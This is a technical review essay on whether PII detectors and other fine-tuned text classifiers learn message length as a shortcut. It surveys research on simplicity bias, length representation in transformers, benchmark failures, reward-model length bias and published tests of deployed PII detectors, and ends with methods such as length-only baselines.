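Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as that feature allows. They joined pictures of handwritten digits and vehicles so that a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Either half was enough to classify the image. When they swapped the vehicles at random between test images, the networks' accuracy did not change, but when they swapped the digits, it fell to chance. In experiments on artificial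 data, networks relied only on the simplest feature, even though it could classify just 95% of examples correctly and the more complex ones could classify all of them.

A network may learn something about the vehicles even if its predictions ignore them. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) repeats the digit-and-vehicle experiment, examines the strongest components of the trained weights, and finds that the networks learn information about the vehicles. If this carries over to text, a detector that relies on length may still contain information that could be used to detect personal data.

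*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network learns the simple rule first in one specific case. The label depends on whether two inputs differ (exclusive or, XOR). Neither input helps by itself, somewhat as the same digits can be personal after one phrase and harmless after another. A third input, the shortcut, usually agrees with the label. In a two-layer network trained by SGD, the response to the shortcut grows exponentially and soon determines almost every prediction. By the time this growth slows, most examples have little loss left, and the network hardly learns XOR. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn XOR without the shortcut.

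The full theorem applies only when the share of conflicting examples shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. In a simulation with 10% conflicting examples, the network's response to XOR also stayed small. With larger shares, some neurons learned XOR and others kept the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified single neuron. With 10% conflicting examples, its response to the shortcut settles at ln 9, the same value as in the two-input detector. XOR then grows at a rate of 0.40 and eventually overtakes the shortcut. With 1% conflicting examples, the rate is 0.09.

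Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression, in which a good rule keeps down the total number of nats needed to describe the rule and the labels it leaves uncertain. Knowing the length leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty about each message's label, and a 99% content cue leaves 0.056. If the content rule takes 1,000 nats more to describe than the length rule, it becomes the better choice after about 3,700 messages, because it saves 0.269 nats on each. More data can therefore help a model stop relying on a very simple shortcut, even when the new messages have the same bias. Marty and colleagues add that more data can also make a complicated, unreliable cue worth learning.

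### How a transformer can represent length

A transformer, the type of network used in BERT and most later language models, receives a message as a sequence of tokens and has to compute the message's length from them. Many transformers add a signal to each token that marks its position, so the last token of a 60-token message carries the signal for position 60. A transformer can also compute length with attention, the operation that lets tokens draw information from one another. If an attention unit averages equally over n tokens, and the opening marker has the value 1 while the others have 0, the result is 1/n, which is 0.05 for 20 tokens and 0.01 for 100.

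The final classification step can also make the output depend on length. Some classifiers score every token and keep the highest score. In a longer message, more tokens can score highly by chance.

Experiments show that language models represent length. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) trained a probe, a small model that reads the internal activations of a larger one, to estimate the number of words in a sentence from BERT's averaged activations. In the higher layers, the estimate depended mostly on full stops and the end-of-input marker, which retain information about their position. This is compatible with Baillargeon and Lamontagne's finding that RoBERTa learns a length shortcut mainly in its encoder layers rather than its embeddings.

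*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. After the model's first layer, a linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters since the last line break. When the researchers replaced the internal count with the count for a different position, the model's line-break prediction changed. The model therefore uses this count, although it covers only one line rather than a whole message.

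Other studies concern the length of text that a model writes. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) estimated the number of tokens generated so far very accurately from attention in the second layer. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) estimated the length of the whole answer with a linear probe, and lengthened or shortened answers by shifting the activations along the probe's direction. Only the BERT result is about the length of an input, which is what a PII detector would use, but together these studies make it likely that a language model already encodes something close to a word count before a developer fine-tunes it.

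### Which of two features does a language model use?

Only experiments can show whether length is more available than personal data in a real language model, but researchers have studied similar questions. Warstadt and colleagues reported in 2020 that RoBERTa could represent grammatical features after little pretraining, but needed far more before it used them over surface features such as sentence length. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues found that which feature a fine-tuned model uses depends on how easily a probe can extract each one and on how much of the training data contradicts the shortcut.

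Experiments from August 2026 compared many more features. In one, researchers trained a classifier to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. Language and code predicted the label equally well, so the classifier could learn either. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified by language. The researchers built 663 such pairs from 37 features and trained on each pair in both directions (in this example, also separating English code from Spanish prose), for a total of 1,326 contests. For some classifiers, they fine-tuned all of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. For others, they left the model unchanged and trained a probe on its activations, averaged over the passage.

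The researchers then gave each feature a strength score, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two features' scores predicts which one the classifier will follow, and by how much. The researchers tested this by leaving out a pair and calculating the scores from all the others. They correctly predicted the left-out pair's winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The strongest features included language and leetspeak, a spelling style that replaces letters with digits. Several features that matter for AI safety were among the weakest: lying, harmful advice, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and a writer's references to being an AI. All of these, especially harmful advice, were stronger under fine-tuning in a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

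For probes, a feature's strength mostly reflects how far it shifts the averaged activations. Suppose one feature shifts them by ±a and the other by ±b, where a and b are vectors. If the features always agree in training, the probe learns the direction a + b. When they disagree, the activations shift by a − b, and the probe's score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

So the feature with the larger shift determines the verdict. The squares appear for the same reason that scale counted twice in the two-input detector.

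This relationship was much weaker for fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model could respond strongly to a random string inserted once in a passage, even though the string had little effect on the averaged activations. An account number is a similar string, so a fine-tuned PII detector may detect one better than a probe that averages activations over a long message.

Neither length nor personal data was among the 37 features. The researchers treated length as a possible source of error, matched it across the test passages, and found that it predicted the winner only 53% of the time. It is therefore still unknown how strong a feature length is. It might be strong because, like language and leetspeak, it is a property of the whole passage. The researchers, who had AI agents do most of the execution, were about 80% confident in the overall story and expected at least one of their conclusions to be wrong.

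They also tried to steer classifiers towards the weaker feature by adding examples in which the features disagreed. The effect depended on the number of these examples, not their share of the data, whereas only the share matters in the two-input detector. In another attempt, they added one complete group of conflicting examples, which is like adding short messages with PII while still leaving out long messages without it. The classifier then handled the missing group correctly for 69% of pairs, but consistently failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

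A simpler method was to name the intended feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages by how many specific figures they used and to ignore everything else. Fine-tuned classifiers moved towards the named feature in the large majority of cases. The main exceptions were features that were already among the strongest and had little room to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the method also worked well for lying and the other safety-relevant features. The averaged probes barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. A developer who fine-tunes a language model as a PII detector could therefore put the definition of PII in the prompt, with an instruction to ignore length. This would take little effort, but the experiments did not test it against a length shortcut.

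## How much harm does a length shortcut do?

The best measurements of this harm come from tasks other than PII detection. Researchers have trained classifiers on reviews, plot descriptions and news articles in which length predicted the label, then tested them on texts where it did not. The drop in performance ranged from a few percentage points to complete failure.

### Reviews sorted by length

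Baillargeon and Lamontagne met the problem while trying to warn insurance analysts early about claims that would become very costly. The files on those claims differed in length from the files on ordinary ones. Most public datasets have no such difference, so the researchers created one in four of them: favourable and unfavourable reviews from Amazon and from Yelp, the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, and QNLI, which pairs questions with possible answers.

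They deleted whole examples from the training data, without shortening any text, until length separated the classes. For Amazon, they kept only the negative reviews above 92 tokens and the positive ones below. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa and split the ordinary test set into a Gap test of aligned examples, which fit the training pattern, and a Reverse test of conflicting examples, which are short negative reviews and long positive ones.

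RoBERTa scored 95% on Gap and 94% on Reverse when it trained on the full Amazon data, so the Reverse reviews are no harder to classify from their wording. When it trained on the separated data, it scored 100% on Gap and 0% on Reverse for Amazon, Yelp and QNLI, as described earlier. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, its accuracy on Reverse was 13%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The model scored 53% on the ordinary Amazon test set, which combines Gap and Reverse, because 53% of those reviews happen to fit the length rule.

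The zeros come from an experiment in which, as with the pictures of stars and moons, no training example contradicts the shortcut. The experiment therefore shows which rule RoBERTa learns when more than one fits the training data, but we can learn little from it about what happens when some examples contradict the length rule. Baillargeon and Lamontagne studied that case by letting the lengths of the two classes overlap. For an overlap of 50% on Amazon, they kept only negative reviews above 60 tokens and positive ones below 125, so both kinds occur between those limits.

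| Overlap in training | Amazon: Gap | Amazon: Reverse | Amazon: ordinary test | Yelp: Gap | Yelp: Reverse | Yelp: ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (about 90%) | 95% | 94% | 95% | 98% | 97% | 98% |
| 80% | 97% | 77% | 88% | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 50% | 98% | 38% | 70% | 99% | 43% | 75% |
| 25% | 99% | 15% | 60% | 100% | 19% | 64% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 53% | 100% | 0% | 56% |

Accuracy on Gap rises as accuracy on Reverse falls. A developer whose test data had the same bias as the training data would see the score improve while the model got worse. At 50% overlap, the Amazon model did worse than random guessing on the conflicting reviews, even though length was unreliable in a large part of its training data.

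Each figure comes from a single training run, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The large drops are unlikely to be, since they follow the same steady pattern on both datasets. A more serious limitation is that the exceptions to the length rule all have middling lengths. At 50% overlap, the Amazon training data contains no positive review longer than 125 tokens, so nothing in it shows that a 300-token review can be positive. In the invented set of 10,000 messages, 500 long messages have no PII, and some of them could be very long. A detector trained on those messages would have better evidence against the shortcut than RoBERTa had here.

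The choice of model made almost no difference. Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the Yelp experiment without overlap on a larger version of RoBERTa, on Electra, which has a different pretraining task, and on BigBird, which can process longer texts. All three scored 100% on Gap and less than 0.03% on Reverse.

They also trained one part of RoBERTa at a time. Training only the encoder, the stack of layers that use attention, again gave 100% on Gap and 0% on Reverse. Training only the classification head, which turns the encoder's output into a prediction, gave 98% on Gap and 51% on Reverse. Training only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into numbers, gave about 55% on both. That model had learned neither length nor sentiment, so its score does not rule out a role for the embeddings when the whole network trains together. The result for the head suggests that a pretrained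 encoder already provides usable information about sentiment, and that fine-tuning the encoder on biased data can increase the model's reliance on length.

### When the wording is a weaker guide

Freezing the encoder does not reliably protect against a length shortcut, however. Grunenwald and colleagues froze DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained only a linear classifier on its averaged output to tell thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. In the experiment that appears to use length as the shortcut, the shortcut agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other, or 80% overall. Averaged over three runs, the classifier scored 79.4% on data like the training data and 20.9% on a test where the shortcut always conflicted with the label. If the first test had the same 80% mix as the training data, the classifier was right on about 94%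 of the examples where the shortcut agreed with the label.

This setup resembles the PII example more than a complete separation does, because a fifth of the training examples contradicted the shortcut. It still produced a gap of more than 70 points between aligned and conflicting examples. One likely reason is that a short plot description often indicates genre only weakly.

A further experiment supports that explanation. Grunenwald and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some examples, which made the wording a less reliable guide to the label but left the shortcut as reliable as before. With no wrong labels, ordinary training reached 54% on the conflicting plots. With 20% wrong labels it reached 20%, about the same as in the main experiment, and with 25% it reached 13%. A PII detector could have the same problem if its annotators often disagreed about whether a name or number is personal.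 Their inconsistency would make the content a less reliable guide, so a link between length and the label would do more damage.

### A detector that called almost every article fake

In all these experiments, researchers created the link on purpose. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) examines one that arose from ordinary data collection, in a dataset called Ax-to-Grind. It contains about 10,000 Urdu news items, half of them fake. The fake items average 117 words and the real items 35. Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and it classified held-out articles from the same dataset with 93% accuracy.

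Haroon then applied the model to Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, with 6,711 fake articles and 6,677 real ones. The model classified 13,350 of the 13,388 articles (99.7%) as fake. Its accuracy was 50.1%.

A length rule would produce this outcome. Suppose the model learned to call any article over about 75 words fake, a threshold roughly halfway between the average lengths of real and fake articles in Ax-to-Grind. Notri-Fact articles average 160 to 170 words in both classes, about twice that threshold, so the rule would call most of them fake. The average Notri-Fact article is also longer than about 90% of the articles in Ax-to-Grind. In the opposite direction, a model trained on Notri-Fact, where length is only weakly related to the label, reached 77% accuracy on Ax-to-Grind.

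One of the reported figures makes the failure look stranger than it was. Haroon gives a "macro F1" of 0.005. F1 combines precision, the share of a class's predictions that are right, with recall, the share of its members that the model finds, and macro F1 is the average over the classes. A model that calls everything fake on balanced data has an F1 of about 0.67 for the fake class and 0 for the real class, so its macro F1 is about 0.33. The value 0.005 fits the real class alone. An accuracy of 50.1% implies that about 17 of the 38 articles the model called real were real, which gives

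F1 (real) = 2 × 17 / (38 + 6,677) = 0.005

The correct macro F1 is then about 0.34. Any model that gives nearly all articles the same label would produce these numbers, whatever the reason. This contradicts Haroon's argument that a score this low is possible only if the model applied a single rule unrelated to meaning.

The real and fake items in Ax-to-Grind also differ in source as well as length. In *Ax-to-Grind Urdu*, Harris, Liu and colleagues (2024) report taking the real items from the websites of newspapers and news channels, and the fake ones from fact-checking sites, crowdsourcing and the captions of fake videos and images. A model could therefore have learned the newspapers' house style and treated everything else as fake. The two collections also differ in subject. Politics dominates the common words in Ax-to-Grind, while cricket and films feature heavily in Notri-Fact. Notri-Fact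 also joins each headline to the body of its article.

Haroon tried to isolate length by cutting every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words, then training and testing again. F1 barely changed, from 0.929 to 0.922, but the cut removes only part of the difference in length. Real articles average 35 words, so many end before the limit, while long fake articles now have exactly 50 words, a difference a model could still use. The median article in the dataset has only 39 tokens, so the cut left more than half of the articles unchanged. Testing the model trained on shortened articles on shortened Notri-Fact articles would have been more informative. If it no longer labelled nearly all of them fake, length would be a much stronger explanation.

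A similar failure on English news also suggests caution about blaming length. Haroon trained a model on WELFake, where fake articles average 893 words and real ones 679, and tested it on ISOT, where fake articles average 429 and real ones 395. The model again labeled nearly every article the same way. But it processed only the first 256 tokens of each article, and the average WELFake article has more than 1,100, so truncation removed most of the difference in length. If the reported F1 of 0.006 again describes the real class, the model labeled nearly everything fake. A rule that long articles are fake would have labeled too many articles real instead, because ISOT's articles are shorter.

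Length is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the Urdu failure. The practical harm is clearer, since a model with 93% accuracy on its own held-out data was useless on another collection in the same language.

### Essays

Automated essay scoring has had a similar problem for decades. *Beyond Essay Length* (2004), a study by the testing company ETS, found that an early version of ETS's scoring program explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what essay length predicted. A later version did significantly better.

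Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, tested whether newer systems also benefit from length. They modified a simple neural network that averages its outputs over the words of an essay. Instead of dividing the summed outputs by the essay's own length, they divided by the average length for that essay question, so shorter essays produced smaller totals. On ASAP, a standard set of school essays where length and score have a correlation of 0.70, this raised agreement with human graders from 73.6 to 76.6, on a scale where 100 is perfect. More elaborate neural systems reached 76.4. On essays from the TOEFL English test, where the correlation is 0.59, the change brought no gain, and the network stayed below the best earlier system.

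They conclude that earlier systems may owe some of their success on ASAP to length. The detailed scores make this less certain, because about 70% of the gain came from one of the eight essay questions, and that question had an unusually low correlation between length and score. The same change made almost no difference to a version built on XLNet, a large pretrained language model.

Essay grading differs from PII detection because a longer essay often contains more of what graders reward. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows how a correlation between length and score can mislead here. Six language models graded written answers, and within each question, longer answers received higher scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But one AI writer's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's, and the two writers' average scores were nearly identical (0.875 and 0.868). Within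 a question, the longer answers covered more of the points in the marking guide. The graders rewarded that coverage, and extra words without it did not raise the score.

Some models use length too little. *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026) compared small language models with a baseline that converted essay length directly into a score. The baseline agreed with human graders better than any of the models did. In 11 of 12 set-ups, the models became harsher relative to the human graders as essays grew longer. Unlike a trained PII detector, these models were not trained on labelled examples for their task, so they could not learn the link between length and score that way.

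### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model further. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people chose the one they preferred. The chosen answers tend to be longer, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, so a reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on school mathematics questions, where correctness does not depend on length. For each question they prepared an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

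| Reward model | Correct answer at normal length | Correct answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

At equal lengths, the DeBERTa model could not tell right answers from wrong ones. It scored 83.7% on padded answers because it preferred longer answers, which happened to favour the correct ones. The four newer models made more mistakes when the correct answer was long. Their developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that this overcorrected. Ranking a wrong answer above a right one is unjustified even if padding makes the right one worse to read. A PII detector overcorrected in the same way could start to miss addresses in long letters.

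Fein and colleagues also measured how much the preference reduces accuracy. They generated 64 answers to each question and used each reward model to pick the best. The DeBERTa model's picks were correct 32.8% of the time, and 36.4% after the researchers removed the direction in its activations that encoded length. The newer models' accuracy hardly changed, and most of them were correct between 65% and 72% of the time before and after. Their scores had almost no correlation with length on these answers even before the removal, although they had penalised padding heavily in the other test. The harm a bias does may therefore depend on the texts being scored.

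### Overlap in training and change in use

The Amazon figures allow a rough calculation of how much damage to expect. Let A be a model's accuracy on aligned examples, C its accuracy on conflicting ones, and s the share of aligned examples among the texts it meets in use. Its overall accuracy is then

sA + (1 − s)C

The overlap between the classes in training strongly affects A and C, and s depends on where the model is deployed. At 50% overlap, A was 98% and C was 38%. If 90% of the incoming reviews were aligned, the model would score 92%, only three points below the model trained on unaltered data. If half were aligned, it would score 68%, and if 10% were, it would score 44%.

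The calculation treats C as fixed, but some conflicting examples are harder than others. A positive Amazon review of 110 tokens resembles some of the training reviews at 50% overlap, while one of 400 tokens resembles none of them. C is likely to fall further if the texts the classifier receives in use are much longer or shorter than the exceptions in its training data.

Lengths can also shift for both classes together, as they did between the two Urdu collections. Suppose a PII detector relies entirely on length, and a company moves it from mixed correspondence to an archive of letters, nearly all of them long. The detector would flag almost every letter. If the company moved it to text messages, it would flag almost nothing. If half of the documents in each collection contain PII, accuracy is about 50% in both cases, but only the failure on text messages exposes personal data.

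## What is known about PII detectors in use?

Nobody appears to have published an audit showing that a deployed PII detector relies on length. But the developers of three real systems have published tests of how their detectors respond to changes in wording, format or source. The systems are OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a chat filter from the gaming platform Roblox, and a detector that the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses on messages to its AI agent.

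### Privacy Filter with and without a clue

Privacy Filter labels text token by token, and each of its eight layers can use only the token itself and the 128 tokens on either side. It therefore has less access to a message's total length than a message-level detector has. On PII-Masking-300k, a multilingual benchmark of synthetic texts, OpenAI reports a token-level F1 of 96.0%, or 97.4% after excluding about 10,000 detected items that the benchmark seems to have left unlabelled by mistake.

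Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model independently and counted a detection as correct only if its boundaries matched exactly. F1 was 85.5% on texts from the same benchmark but only about 46% on SPY, the synthetic legal questions and medical consultations. On the medical half of SPY, recall was 82% and precision was 32%. SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so correctly detecting a doctor's name counts as a false positive. After OpenAI fine-tuned Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training texts, its token-level F1 on SPY rose from 54.5% to 96.2%. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from a mismatch between the model and SPY that a little training could remove.

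OpenAI also measured how much the model relies on the words around an item. It generated three sets of about 1,200 English inputs each: one with a clue before the item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), one with a clue after it ("442 222 47571 is my home landline number"), and one with the item alone. The table gives recall for each set.

| Kind of PII | Item alone | Clue after | Clue before |
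|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds | 58.4% | 70.5% | 86.3% |
| Phone numbers | 31.8% | 57.4% | 91.9% |
| Account numbers | 79.7% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Addresses | 21.4% | 36.8% | 41.4% |
| Email addresses | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |

The results suggest that Privacy Filter uses context, as it should, but it may also flag very short inputs less often. That would lower recall in the first column too, where the inputs have no clue and are several words shorter. Inputs in the other two columns are about equally long, so length can hardly explain why recall for phone numbers differs by more than 34 points between them. It could still explain part of the difference between a clue after the number and no clue. A fourth set of inputs, with neutral words in place of the clue, would have separated the effects of context and length.

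Missing a bare number may not be a mistake, either, because nothing in "442 222 47571" indicates that it belongs to a private person, as OpenAI's category requires. When OpenAI released the model, it warned that the model can redact too much or too little when context is limited, particularly in short sequences. For a company whose customers answer "What's your number?" with digits alone, a recall of 31.8% would be a serious problem whatever the cause.

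Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, made a similar comparison in which length may have varied less. They used a language model to generate about 17,000 texts containing PII. Some texts named the type of PII, as in "Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011", and others left it out, as in "Order was delivered to 209011". They then measured how often three widely used detectors found no PII at all. On the simplest texts, leaving out the type raised this rate from 22% to 39% for Piiranha, from 3% to 12% for Microsoft's Presidio, and from 54% to 91% for Starpii, which its developers trained on program code.

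These results suggest that context matters more than length. They are not conclusive, because the language model may have written the two kinds of text differently in other ways, and Singh and Narayanan did not check that it always left the type out when told to.

OpenAI also tested Privacy Filter on long texts in which a user says that "marigold" will refer to an electricity account number and gives the number only much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two statements grew. A detector can therefore do worse on long messages because the clue is far from the item, even if it doesn't use length as evidence.

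Detection also depends on how an item is written, even though a phone number is just as personal in words as in digits. Recall was 63.1% when extra spaces broke up the items and 67.4% when numbers were spelled out digit by digit ("two six eight"). Precision was only 27.3% on items in the phonetic alphabet, where words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names. These figures are rough because each test used 115 to 270 examples.

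### A chat filter that scored 94% and 45%

Roblox's detector is closer to the running example because it classifies a whole snippet of chat. The company had used it for about a year when it made the model public in November 2025. Roblox built it by fine-tuning XLM-RoBERTa and reports an F1 of 94.3% on more than 47,000 samples of its own chat. On a public dataset of student essays, which Roblox split into sentences, F1 was 45.5%, still the best of the six models Roblox compared.

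The 49-point fall resembles the failures of the length-trained review classifiers, and essay sentences may well differ in length from chat snippets. But the two tests also define PII differently. Roblox forbids users from asking for personal information as well as sharing it. ROOST, which distributes open-source safety tools, gives "What school do you go to" as an example of a message that safety teams want to catch although it contains no personal data. In the essays, a sentence counted as positive only if it contained PII, so a detector that had learned Roblox's definition perfectly would still make errors on them.

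Differences in labelling can be large enough to produce such a fall. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used a language model to relabel two synthetic benchmarks under detailed written definitions. The original labels in one of them, from the AI4Privacy project, marked "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport. For five kinds of identifier, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples were positive only under the original labels. When Hsu and Berlin scored the same predictions against both sets of labels, their own detector's recall for social security numbers was 92.3% under the new labels and 23.7% under the old ones.

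The new labels are open to dispute, since two other language models used as judges agreed with them in only 68% and 72% of a sample of the AI4Privacy disagreements. Even so, a 69-point gap appeared with the detector and texts unchanged.

F1 also depends on how common PII is. On Roblox's chat, the detector finds 98% of the positive messages at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If half of the messages were positive, these rates would give an F1 of 98.5%. If one message in 100 were positive, there would be about as many false alarms as correct detections, and F1 would be 66%. Most sentences in an essay contain no PII, so splitting the essays probably lowered the score in this way. (Roblox reported the F1 at the best threshold for each dataset, which would recover some of the loss.)

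The same model has since done much worse on chat, with an F1 of 63.4% on the internal test that Roblox refreshed for the detector's second version, released in 2026. The first version received only the words of the speaker under evaluation, while the second, which scored 90.5%, also received the surrounding conversation. The second version's input holds at most 512 tokens, and the software drops the oldest turns first. Input length now depends partly on how much the participants have already written. If people tend to exchange contact details late in a conversation, a long input could become a new shortcut.

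Roblox looked for biases in its training data. It expected a model trained only on real chat to do best on the most common requests, which are for social media handles, and to miss rarer ones such as phone numbers, so it generated synthetic chat lines to add examples of the rarer ones. It does not mention length among the biases it describes, but its selection of messages for labelling may have mattered. One method favoured messages on which an earlier model was unsure, and another looked for messages from users whose other messages the filter had blocked. If those messages were unusually short or long, the selection could have created or removed a link between length and PII.

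### Synthetic and merged benchmarks

Most public benchmarks in these comparisons, including SPY, the AI4Privacy datasets and NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII, consist of generated text, so message length depends partly on the instructions given to the generator. A high score is also weak evidence of performance on less tidy text. The second version of Roblox's detector reached 99.2% on Nemotron-PII and 99.8% on a recent AI4Privacy dataset, but about 90% on chat.

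*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports how often four PII detectors found social security numbers in scanned documents that people had annotated by hand. Recall was 97% for Presidio, 93% for Google's service, 77% for Amazon's and 70% for Microsoft Azure's. A 27-point difference on such a regular kind of identifier suggests that buyers should not assume one detector will perform like another. None of the four could distinguish a home address from an employer's.

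Developers often combine datasets for variety, but this can introduce a length difference that none of the sources had. Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. Some are PII datasets, and others supply mostly harmless text, such as chatbot conversations and records of AI agents at work. Adding harmless text is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but the resulting mix resembles the invented company's mix of emails and chats, in which the source predicted both the label and the length.

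Here a detector could instead learn that long texts are safe, if the harmless agent records are long and the sentences with PII are as short as the one about the passport. Hsu and Berlin do not report length by label, so it is unclear whether length and label are linked in their data.

A held-out test would not necessarily expose a shortcut that a PII detector has learned. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merges ten datasets into a benchmark of about 2.4 million sequences and keeps the same mix of sources in the training and test portions, so a detector that learned a shortcut based on the source would still pass the test.

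### Rakuten's probes

Rakuten wanted to remove PII from customers' messages in English and Japanese before its systems processed them further. It could not train a detector on real customer data, so the training messages were all synthetic. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, published in 2025 by Goodfire, the interpretability company that worked on the project, compares several detectors on synthetic and real messages.

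Most of them were probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that runs alongside Rakuten's main one. The probes used activations from a middle layer to classify each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Some used the raw activations. Others used the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that converts activations into many features (here 32,768), only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. For comparison, Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller language model, on the same task.

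The real messages varied more in format and length than the synthetic ones and contained a different mix of PII. The SAE probes generalized to the real messages considerably better than the raw probes. The SAE probes matched DeBERTa's recall when a detector had to mark an item's exact boundaries, but DeBERTa did better when marking half of the item was enough. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

The raw and SAE probes started from the same language model and training messages, so how a detector represents a message can affect how well it transfers to new data. Length may have contributed to the raw probes' losses, but Goodfire changed format, length and the mix of PII at once. An SAE could help investigate this because a developer can inspect which features a probe uses. Goodfire says the features were easy to interpret in early checks, but it did not publish those checks.

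Goodfire took one precaution against length by splitting the texts into chunks of at most 128 tokens. In testing, each chunk shared 32 tokens with the next. A 300-token message becomes three chunks, so the probes never receive activations computed from the whole message. Goodfire explains that activations grow in norm, or overall size, as the context gets longer, and warns that probes can have trouble generalising without a control for sequence length.

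A linear probe, for example, flags a token when the weighted sum of its activations, w · h, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a harmless word scores 0.9 near the start of a message. If the word's activations are 20% larger near the end of a long message but otherwise unchanged, it scores 1.08 and the probe raises a false alarm. (Goodfire's best probes used decision trees instead, but these also compare activations with fixed thresholds.) This can happen even without a link between length and PII in the training data, if the training messages were shorter than the real ones.

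### Results by text length

Comparing a detector's scores on datasets with shorter and longer texts cannot isolate the effect of length, because the subject usually changes too. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) uses a collection of online posts averaging 260 characters and a collection of legal documents averaging 3,918. The legal documents also contain more PII about each person, 5.7 items compared with 3.3 in the posts. A detector might score better on one collection because of any of these differences.

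Comparisons within one kind of text are more useful. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) grouped clinical texts by number of tokens and measured how well three models found the personal details in them. F1 fell by 5% to 25% as the texts got longer. Length can therefore matter in practice, but F1 combines false alarms and missed items, which have different causes. A detector that treats length as a sign of PII would raise more false alarms in long texts, whereas one that fails to use distant clues would miss more items. The drop may also arise because longer clinical texts describe more complicated cases.

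A detector can raise more false alarms in long texts without having learned to use length as a shortcut. Hsu and Berlin split texts into chunks where necessary and gave each text the highest score of any of its chunks. Suppose each harmless chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. A text of 20 such chunks then has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of at least one false alarm, even though the detector treats every chunk alike. Hsu and Berlin divided 600 conversations into short, medium and long groups to measure speed, but did not report accuracy for each group.

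PII detectors in use depend on nearby wording and on format, and their scores can vary greatly between datasets. None of these comparisons varies message length alone, so they don't show how much of that variation, if any, comes from detectors using message length as a shortcut.

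## How can you test whether a detector relies on length?

The most direct test is to change the length of a message while keeping its PII fixed and see whether the detector's output changes. This test takes some care to set up, so a developer can first use simpler checks on the training data and ordinary test results to decide whether it is worth the effort. Running the detector on messages from another source gives an idea of how much relying on length harms its performance in practice.

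### What length alone can predict

A table of counts is enough to reveal the link between length and PII in the invented set of 10,000 messages. With real word counts, a developer can train a length-only baseline, a classifier whose only input is message length, and score it on held-out messages. A small decision tree works well because it can detect a link even when PII doesn't steadily rise or fall with length, for instance when it is most common in medium-length messages. The baseline scores 90% on the running example, against 50% for guessing.

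The method comes from research on sentence pairs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. Judging whether one sentence follows from another requires seeing both, so the classifier should do no better than always choosing the most common label. It did better on six of ten datasets. On SNLI it scored 69%, close to the result Gururangan and colleagues reported the same year, and on one dataset it beat the best published system that used both sentences.

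In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) applied the same idea to ISOT, the English news collection that Haroon also used. Its real articles come from Reuters and its fake ones from sites that fact-checkers had flagged. Each article has a subject label, such as "politicsNews" for real articles and "politics" or "left-news" for fake ones. No label occurs in both classes, so a classifier given only the subject label classified every article correctly.

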